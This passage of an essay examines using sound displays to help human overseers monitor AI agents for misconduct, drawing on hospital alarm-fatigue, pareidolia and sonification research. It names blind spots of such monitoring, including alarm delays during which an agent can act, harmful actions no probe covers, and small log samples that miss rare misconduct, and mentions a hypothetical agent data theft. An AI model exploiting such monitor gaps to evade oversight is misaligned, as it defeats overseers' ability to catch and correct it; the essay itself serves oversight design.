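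Much of the noise is avoidable. One patient in Drew's study had an irregular heartbeat that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the alarm limit of 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. An agent that tests a company's security could similarly set off a probe for hacking all day. That agent needs its own alarm limits, and someone should review them, because a limit that suits harmless tests may also hide a real attack.

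Another remedy is to wait before sounding an alarm. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan unit for newborns, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. With a 30-second delay, the monitors would have raised only the other 13%. But an agent that acts once a second can take 30 actions during that delay. Delaying an alarm makes sense when it tracks a slowly changing score, but not when it warns of an action that can't be undone.

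All this research is about alarms, so it doesn't show that people would tire of a continuous tone in the same way. But the display's warnings would be alarms, and colleagues would probably treat an overseer's reports as alarms too.

### Hearing things that aren't there

People can hear meaningful patterns in noise, especially when they expect them. Ghost hunters, for example, make recordings in which they believe they hear the voices of the dead. *Paranormal experiences, sensory-processing sensitivity, and the priming of pareidolia* (Williams and Blagrove, 2022) describes an earlier study in which 36% of participants reported voices in random noise after watching videos about such recordings.

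In another experiment, Nees and Phillips told some of their 27 students that the study was paranormal research. These students reported more voices in unclear recordings than the others did, but listeners didn't agree on what the supposed ghosts were saying. Williams and Blagrove repeated the experiment with 61 people and only partly confirmed the result. Those who expected ghosts didn't hear more voices in unclear recordings than the others did. They did hear more voices in the ghost recordings than in real speech hidden in noise, a difference the other group didn't show.

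Expectation doesn't always have a large effect, but it can mislead an overseer who has just learned that an agent is under suspicion. The best remedy is not to tell the listener which agent it is. A colleague can place its recording among several from ordinary runs of the same kind, and the overseer can judge each one in writing before seeing any logs. The finding is stronger if a second listener independently picks out the same moment.

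Listeners also mistake anything odd for the thing they are listening for. Gomez-Quintana and colleagues attribute the clinicians' false alarms partly to this. The clinicians noticed something abnormal but often forgot that a seizure also has to change in pitch as it develops. Hearing more examples of unusual but harmless runs would help overseers avoid the same mistake.

### When everything sounds calm

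A quiet display may reassure people more than it should. With the figures from the rarity example, hearing nothing wrong lowers the chance that an episode involves misconduct from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 7,100, but only for misconduct that affects the sound. A harmful action that no probe or event sound covers is as likely to go unnoticed with a quiet display as with the display switched off.

Simply having a monitor can make people feel safe. Staff in the Swedish hospitals described colleagues who attached monitors without thinking about what they wanted to learn from them. Some also found it harder to decide to remove a monitor than to leave it on, because the monitor gave a sense of security. A company could likewise keep a sonification running mainly because turning it off would feel irresponsible.

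Overseers can check for problems the display missed by reading the logs of randomly chosen runs that sounded normal, but a small sample can miss rare misconduct. If reviewers read 300 of these runs and find no misconduct, they can be 95% confident only that it occurs in fewer than about 1% of normal-sounding runs. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs. Automatic monitors can read far more, and can look for problems the display doesn't cover.

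### Who heard it?

Suppose an overseer hears a strange rattle at 2.15 and decides it is nothing, then the company discovers a data theft the next day. The log records what the agent did, but nobody can tell what the overseer heard, whether they noticed it, or why they ignored it. After the death in 2010, investigators knew the alarms had occurred but had to rely on staff's memories for whether anyone had heard them.

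Besides recording the sound, the company should store the original data, the version of the mapping, and the volume setting, so that someone can reproduce what came through the headphones. A single key could let the overseer mark a moment and add a short note. For serious warnings, the system should require a response and record when it came. The Swedish hospitals required staff to confirm their most serious alarms at the bedside and recorded when they did, which made it possible to measure response times.

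One person should also be responsible for listening. A doctor in the Swedish study described alarms that went unanswered because each team member thought someone else was responsible for them. Sounds from a loudspeaker in an open office could easily go unanswered for the same reason.

### Is sonification itself the problem?

Some of the strongest criticism of sonification comes from within the field. In 2019, Neuhoff argued that it had largely failed to catch on for complex data, and that most examples in everyday use were simple signals such as a seatbelt chime. One reason is that people usually judge things more precisely by eye than by ear. For example, they can tell directions apart about 60 times more finely by sight.

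Neuhoff argues that designers are often musicians, based partly on figures from the field's main conference. The word "music" appears in 74% of its 1,103 papers from 1994 to 2018, and more than 30% of the authors worked in music departments or similar institutions. Musicians are better at following one stream of sound while ignoring others, so they may not realise how confusing their displays are for non-musicians.

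Some sonification projects also have unclear aims. Neuhoff describes a "muddled middle" of projects that try to be both art and science and succeed at neither. *Metrics sonification* (2024) cites a review of astronomy projects, more than 60% of which combined sound with visuals to engage the public. The paper also describes a "mapping problem", where designers often don't know how to connect data and sound meaningfully, so the result can seem arbitrary to listeners. Nees blames the lack of theory partly on a failure to spell out what a theory of sonification should contain. The ICAD programme for July 2026 still included a paper called "What Is Sonification?"

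In an article that Neuhoff cites, Nees answers the charge that sonification has failed by arguing that it is one tool among many and doesn't have to become as common as the bar graph. On this view, sonification succeeds if it conveys the intended information in the right context, as the pulse oximeter does. This fairly answers the complaint about popularity, but it also means that success with oxygen levels is little evidence of success with deception scores, so each new use needs its own test.

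Neuhoff suggests, as one option, replacing pitch and loudness with the sounds of familiar events, such as footsteps, because people naturally listen for objects and events. But for an overseer, familiar sounds bring back the problem of emotion. When Dutt's participants wanted to make the forecasts sound ominous, some tried to imitate approaching footsteps.

The other proposal is to decide at the start whether a display is art or science. A scientific display can still be pleasant, but giving an accurate impression of the data comes first. An overseer's display should be treated as scientific. If a smoother version makes misconduct harder to recognise, the designer should keep the rougher one, as long as people are willing to leave it on.
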